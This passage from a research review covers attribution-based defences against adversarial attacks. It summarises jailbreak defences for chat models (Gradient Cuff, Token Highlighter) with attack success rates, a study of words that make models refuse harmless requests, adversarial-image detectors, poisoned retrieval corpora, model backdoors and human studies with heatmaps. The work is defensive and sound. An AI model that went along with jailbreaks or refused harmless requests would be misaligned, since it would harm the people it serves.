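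However, the estimated slope reflects chance as well as sensitivity. Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt 30% of the time, whatever happens to the embeddings. The refusal rates in two samples of ten replies will typically differ by about 0.2 by chance, and dividing by 0.02 gives a slope of 10, out of a maximum of 50. A prompt can therefore have a steep estimated slope merely because the model refuses it inconsistently. This may help to catch harmful prompts, but it could also lead to refusals of harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

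The method needs up to 110 replies per prompt. Even with many replies generated at once, the time per prompt on Vicuna-7B rose from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds. Hu and colleagues also ran a small test on two models from other families, Gemma-7B and Qwen2-7B. Refusals of encoded harmful requests rose from 1% to 66% on Gemma and from 3% to 100% on Qwen2. They had not generated new jailbreaks for either model, so the test is weak evidence about attacks designed for those models.

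### Token Highlighter: a sensitivity map of the prompt

Token Highlighter comes closest to an ordinary heatmap. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, start from the observation that successful jailbreaks often get the model to begin its reply by agreeing. They define an "affirmation loss", −log P(y | x), where y is the sentence "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." The influence of token i is the length of the gradient with respect to its embedding x_i:

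$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i)=\big\|\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x)\big\|_2 .$$

The software selects the most influential 25% of tokens and multiplies their embeddings by a number β between 0 and 1. The model then answers the weakened prompt. This resembles masking the brightest pixels of an image, except that the tokens keep part of their meaning unless β is zero. The method takes one extra forward and backward pass, far less computation than Gradient Cuff.

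On Vicuna-7B, with β = 0.3 and Llama Guard 2 as the judge, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 73.0% to 14.2%. Gradient Cuff reduced it to 24.3% in the same test. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat was harder to jailbreak, and all the defences brought the success rate close to zero. Hu and colleagues also tried weakening randomly chosen tokens, a control that Jha and colleagues had left out when masking pixels. This protected Vicuna-7B less well, so the gradient does help to find the tokens that matter.

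But the random control hardly affected the quality of ordinary answers, which suggests that quality depends more on how many tokens the defence weakens, and how strongly, than on which ones it picks. The cost of stronger weakening shows when Token Highlighter is combined with Self Reminder, a system prompt that tells the model to act responsibly. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older model, text-davinci-003:

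| Defence | Attack success rate | Win rate on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Self Reminder alone | 42.7% | 68.4% |
| With Token Highlighter, β = 0.5 | 36.2% | 65.3% |
| β = 0.4 | 24.8% | 59.9% |
| β = 0.3 | 2.3% | 53.6% |
| β = 0.2 | 1.5% | 32.8% |

The sudden drop between β = 0.4 and β = 0.3 comes from a single run, so the best setting could easily differ for another model.

The map is useful as an explanation only if someone already has reason to suspect the prompt. In the published GCG examples, all the highlighted tokens were in the part the attacker had added. In harmless questions, the software still had to highlight a quarter of the tokens, so it highlighted words like "How" and "Please" or punctuation marks. Hu and colleagues recommend looking at the map after the model has refused, to see which tokens led to the refusal.

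Chen, who helped to develop both Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter, compared them with five other defences in 2026 and concluded that Token Highlighter offered the best balance of safety, answer quality and speed. The comparison used Vicuna-7B, which is far less capable than current models. Only the developers of a closed model could use either method on it, because both need access to the model's embeddings.

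*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) uses the influence score to locate false answers that an attacker has planted in the documents a language model looks up before answering.

### Harmless words that trigger refusals

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill time on a long flight. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, used attribution to find the words that trigger these refusals. They studied 25 models, including Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3, so their evidence is more recent than most of the work on jailbreaks.

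For each model, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict which prompts the model would refuse, using 30,000 prompts from two public datasets. They applied integrated gradients to this classifier and divided each token's attribution by its frequency in English. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new, harmless prompts around the three highest-scoring tokens. If the classifier predicted a refusal, the researchers added the new prompt to the collection and could use it as the starting point for others. The resulting dataset, OverBench, contains 450,000 prompts.

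When Pu and colleagues tested these prompts on the real models, the Gemma models refused most often, followed by the Phi models. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters refused least. Larger Llama models refused fewer harmless prompts than smaller ones, but larger Gemma and Qwen models refused more. Models from the same family tended to share trigger tokens. Qwen and Gemma models both reacted to "sneak" and to the word ending "ians", while tokens related to theft or insults ranked highly in several families.

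The refusals come from the model itself, but the attributions describe the small classifier, which may have learned to predict refusals from different words than those that trigger the model's refusals. The frequency correction can also distort the ranking by favoring rare tokens. A token with an attribution of 0.3 that makes up one in 1,000 words gets a score of 300, while a token with an attribution of 0.01 that makes up one in a million gets 10,000. A more direct test would replace each suspected word with a neutral synonym and check whether the model then answers.

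### Adversarial images without a heatmap

Vision-language models also accept images, so small numerical perturbations are possible again. The simplest kind, such as CLIP, converts images and texts into embeddings in the same space. To classify an image, it compares the image with sentences such as "a photo of a ship" and picks the closest match. An attacker can use the gradient of these similarities to perturb the image, as with any other image classifier.

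*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each image with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. An attack that makes a picture of a ship more similar to "cat" may leave an unusual pattern in the picture's similarity scores for the other prompts. The detector summarises the scores in 43 numbers, including the average and spread for each category, whether related prompts get similar scores, and how far the scores are from those of clean images. It also slightly shifts or blurs the image, or alters its contrast, and measures how much the scores change. A small neural network then decides whether the image is adversarial.

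The tests covered three image collections, three CLIP-style models and five attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack. When the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, its AUC was between 0.910 and 0.9995. When it was trained only on PGD, its AUC on the other four attacks was between 0.901 and 0.998. It therefore generalised much better than ML-LOO, which missed most FGSM examples after training on C&W.

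Vashagh and Razavi-Far also compared their detector with confidence alone, which the ML-LOO experiments did not do. Their detector had the higher AUC in all 30 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another collection of small photographs. On Tiny ImageNet, confidence alone had the higher AUC in 6 of 15. Computing confidence alone takes only about 6 milliseconds per image, compared with about 30 for the full detector.

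Sensitivity contributes a lot to detection, even though the detector computes no gradients. In one test with PGD on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 74.1% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate using only the category statistics. Adding the measures of how the scores respond to small image changes raised this to 88.3%, and using all 43 numbers raised it to 92.9%.

Adaptive attackers have weakened both jailbreak defences and image detectors, sometimes slightly and sometimes severely. Against such attackers, this detector had an average AUC of 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10. Four detectors that use only distances or densities in the embedding space did worse in the same test, with average AUCs between 0.65 and 0.75.

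## Human studies and deployed systems

In most detection experiments, software analyzes the heatmap. A person could also notice from a heatmap that a classifier is relying on the wrong part of an image, but few studies have tested this on attacked images.

### Heatmaps and attacked photographs

The main test is *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), which recruited 320 people online, 161 to judge everyday photographs from ImageNet and 159 to judge photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each participant saw 30 photographs, each with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third wrongly, and the researchers had attacked the remaining third to make the network mislabel them. Participants did not know which photographs were attacked.

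Some participants saw only the photograph, the label and the confidence. Others also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- an "extremal perturbation" heatmap, which marks the small set of pixels that best supports the label
- a map of the most eye-catching object, made without using the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph

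The table shows how often participants judged the label correctly. Nguyen and colleagues published averages for all images and for ordinary ones. The figures for attacked images are calculated from those averages and could be off by about a point.

| Extra information shown | ImageNet, all images | ImageNet, attacked | Dogs, all images | Dogs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 71% | 61.7% | 68% |
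| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 70% | 60.6% | 65% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 75% | 56.7% | 59% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 72% | 61.7% | 67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 75% | 57.2% | 58% |

Most of the protection came from having a person look at the picture. The network misclassified every attacked image, and people who saw no heatmap rejected 71% of its wrong labels on ImageNet. Grad-CAM did not improve on this rate. Extremal perturbation and similar training images each raised it by about 4 points, but with roughly 300 answers per group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

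On attacked dog images, the same two aids lowered participants' accuracy by about 10 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. Most people can't tell similar breeds apart, and a heatmap that highlights part of a dog's body looks reasonable whichever breed the network names. The aids also made people more trusting. On ordinary dog photographs, participants accepted 73% of the network's labels with either aid and 67% without. The label on an attacked image is always wrong, so anything that makes people accept more labels lowers their accuracy on those images.

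Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. On attacked images, the five who used Grad-CAM were right in 32 of 46 cases (70%), and the six who used similar training images were right in 47 of 64 (73%). These samples are too small to show a difference.

The researchers had also tried plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy for people to use. The plain gradient is the map most closely tied to vulnerability, so the best map for measuring a model's vulnerability may be too noisy to show its users.

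People may prefer the clearer gradient maps of adversarially trained networks. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, six experienced radiologists rated the saliency maps of adversarially trained networks as significantly more interpretable than those of standard ones, on X-rays, CT and MRI scans. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a similar study, in which 65 graduate students rated whether each map explained the network's decision and made them trust it. But maps that increase trust are useful against attacks only if they increase it less when the network's label is wrong, which ratings like these don't measure.

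The study by Nguyen and colleagues has three limits. Two thirds of its images had wrong labels, and people may be less watchful when a system is nearly always right. The attack also did not target the heatmaps, although an attacker can make them look normal. Participants judged only whether a label was right, so the study can't show whether they could tell an attack from an ordinary mistake. Ross and Doshi-Velez also asked about labels in their earlier study of 11 people, who saw no heatmaps.

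### Doctors and altered scans

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that radiologists might easily catch a faint perturbation, because the scan looks the same to them but the model's answer no longer fits it. They therefore tested a harder case, using a generative network to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from others. The altered images fooled a diagnosis model in 251 of the 363 cases it had first classified correctly (69%). The model missed 42 of the 44 cancers that the generator had erased.

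Five breast-imaging specialists then looked at a mixture of real and altered mammograms and labelled each one real, not real or unsure. Without heatmaps, they identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. As training, each specialist also studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, with a picture of the exact difference between the two. Afterwards, two specialists were significantly worse at recognising real mammograms, and the other three did not change significantly on those images. The difference pictures located the alterations more precisely than any heatmap could, so the result is discouraging for the idea that doctors can learn from heatmaps what an attack looks like.

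These images are not adversarial examples in the narrow sense. If the generator adds a convincing tumour, a model that labels the falsified image as cancer has classified it correctly.

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) places more emphasis on the risk of attacks that leave the scan looking normal. Software may sort scans by urgency before a radiologist sees them, or make part of the assessment automatically, and then nobody compares the scan with the software's output in time. How easy these attacks are to catch therefore depends on where in the process a person looks.

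In *When Background Matters* (2026), three medical interns rated attacks on a vision-language model by comparing its answers before and after an attack on the same image, with 30 cases for each type of scan. They gave the top score to attacks that were invisible and produced clinically harmful text. Because the interns saw both answers, the scores don't show whether a doctor who saw only the answer given after the attack would have noticed a problem.

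Evidence from ordinary scans is mixed. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed 82.5% of cases correctly on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. When the explanation led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a clearer benefit. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read the scans about 25% faster. But they had already assessed the same scans without heatmaps, so some of the improvement may come from seeing them a second time. Such tests are uncommon in medical imaging, where the review *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* found that people validated the results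 in only 10 (8%) of the studies of explanation methods.

### What real attackers do

Nearly all defences in this field are meant to stop attackers who compute perturbations, usually from gradients. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for such attackers outside the laboratory. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

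They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages (4,600 in NIST's account), and human analysts had to check them. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset, the attackers had made the page harder to classify, using old, simple techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring parts of the image.

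This sample could easily miss the attacks that researchers study. It contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, whereas a fully successful perturbation would make the detector treat the page as harmless, so no analyst would see it. Incident databases have the same gap because unnoticed attacks aren't reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this. They write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients, and they call for research on how to recognise adversarial examples after the fact.

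Their other two cases suggest why attackers might not bother. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the early ones block attacks that depend on sending many queries. Each layer combines machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is mainly useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not learn which message was detected, or even that machine learning was involved.

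The last case is a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get them past a detector they could only query. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries, but Apruzzese and colleagues argue that human time matters more. Much of that time goes into building attack tools, and if AI coding agents make this faster, evidence from 2021 and 2022 may be a poor guide to what attackers do now.

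*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a more recent paper on security software, also cites no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Outsiders can't see such a model's gradients and usually can't query it. The features of network traffic also constrain one another, so many computed changes would be impossible to carry out.

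Attackers can make adversarial examples without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could try random changes and keep whichever works best.

Most heatmap detectors work well only against attackers who don't adapt to them. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because these attackers are more common. This is probably the best practical argument for heatmap detectors.

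A heatmap detector has two weaknesses, though. The detection experiments used computed perturbations and patches, so they provide little evidence of how it would handle a cropped or blurred logo. An attacker who knows nothing about the detector can also still get through by trying repeatedly, as Carlini did against AmI. The detector would be more useful behind other layers that limit the number of tries.

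### Phishing pages that also fool people

When a phishing page gets past the detector, only the user can still spot it. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people screenshots of 18 phishing pages that had evaded a deployed detector, and of two genuine pages. They described the study as a survey of website content to avoid putting participants on guard. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the screenshot showed a popular brand's page.

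The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5. People who knew the brand were easier to fool than those who didn't. IT experts were more sceptical than other users overall, but not on the first four pages, which were among the most convincing.

The study used real attacks, which is rare in this field, but the result applies to a small and deliberately varied selection. Most of the hundreds of pages the company supplied were crude, and the researchers put the hardest ones first. Participants saw only screenshots, with no other context and no heatmaps, so it is unknown whether highlighting a logo or login box would have helped.

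### Official guidance

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes real cases that are just as low-tech. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people in order to claim unemployment benefits. US prosecutors say a man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The more technical attacks in the taxonomy, such as those on malware detectors and an email filter, were demonstrations by researchers.

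On defences, Vassilev and colleagues are sceptical of detection. They cite Tramèr's theorem and work that bypassed ten detection methods, and note that researchers also broke several defences based on gradient masking. Besides adversarial training, they consider two kinds of defence resilient:

- randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, with a provable guarantee against small ℓ2 changes
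- formal verification, which proves mathematically that no allowed change can alter the answer, but which is hard to scale to large networks

None of the three requires a heatmap, and each reduces accuracy or adds computation. The guidance is voluntary and summarises published research, so it is not independent evidence that heatmap defences fail.

The taxonomy does include explanation methods in its discussion of backdoors, where an attacker plants a hidden trigger in a model during training. One tool, NeuronInspect, uses explanations to detect backdoored models before deployment. Other researchers used explanation methods to design triggers for attacks on malware classifiers.

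### Detectors in use

None of these accounts of working systems describes a product that uses heatmaps or other explanations to detect adversarial examples. Such a product could exist, since companies seldom publish how their defences work.

Draganovic and colleagues studied a phishing detector used by a company. It compares a page with the known websites of each brand and calculates a confidence score for whether the page imitates one of them. The system treats the page as harmless if it is identical to a known site or the score is low, and as phishing if the score is high. Human analysts review the pages in between, and their verdicts help to improve the detector.

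The middle band exists because false alarms annoy customers, and operators of phishing detectors generally accept more missed attacks in order to have fewer false alarms. A heatmap detector would have to catch attacks that this confidence check misses without adding many false alarms. The analysts could instead use heatmaps to work through their queue faster, since a false alarm there takes only a little of their time.
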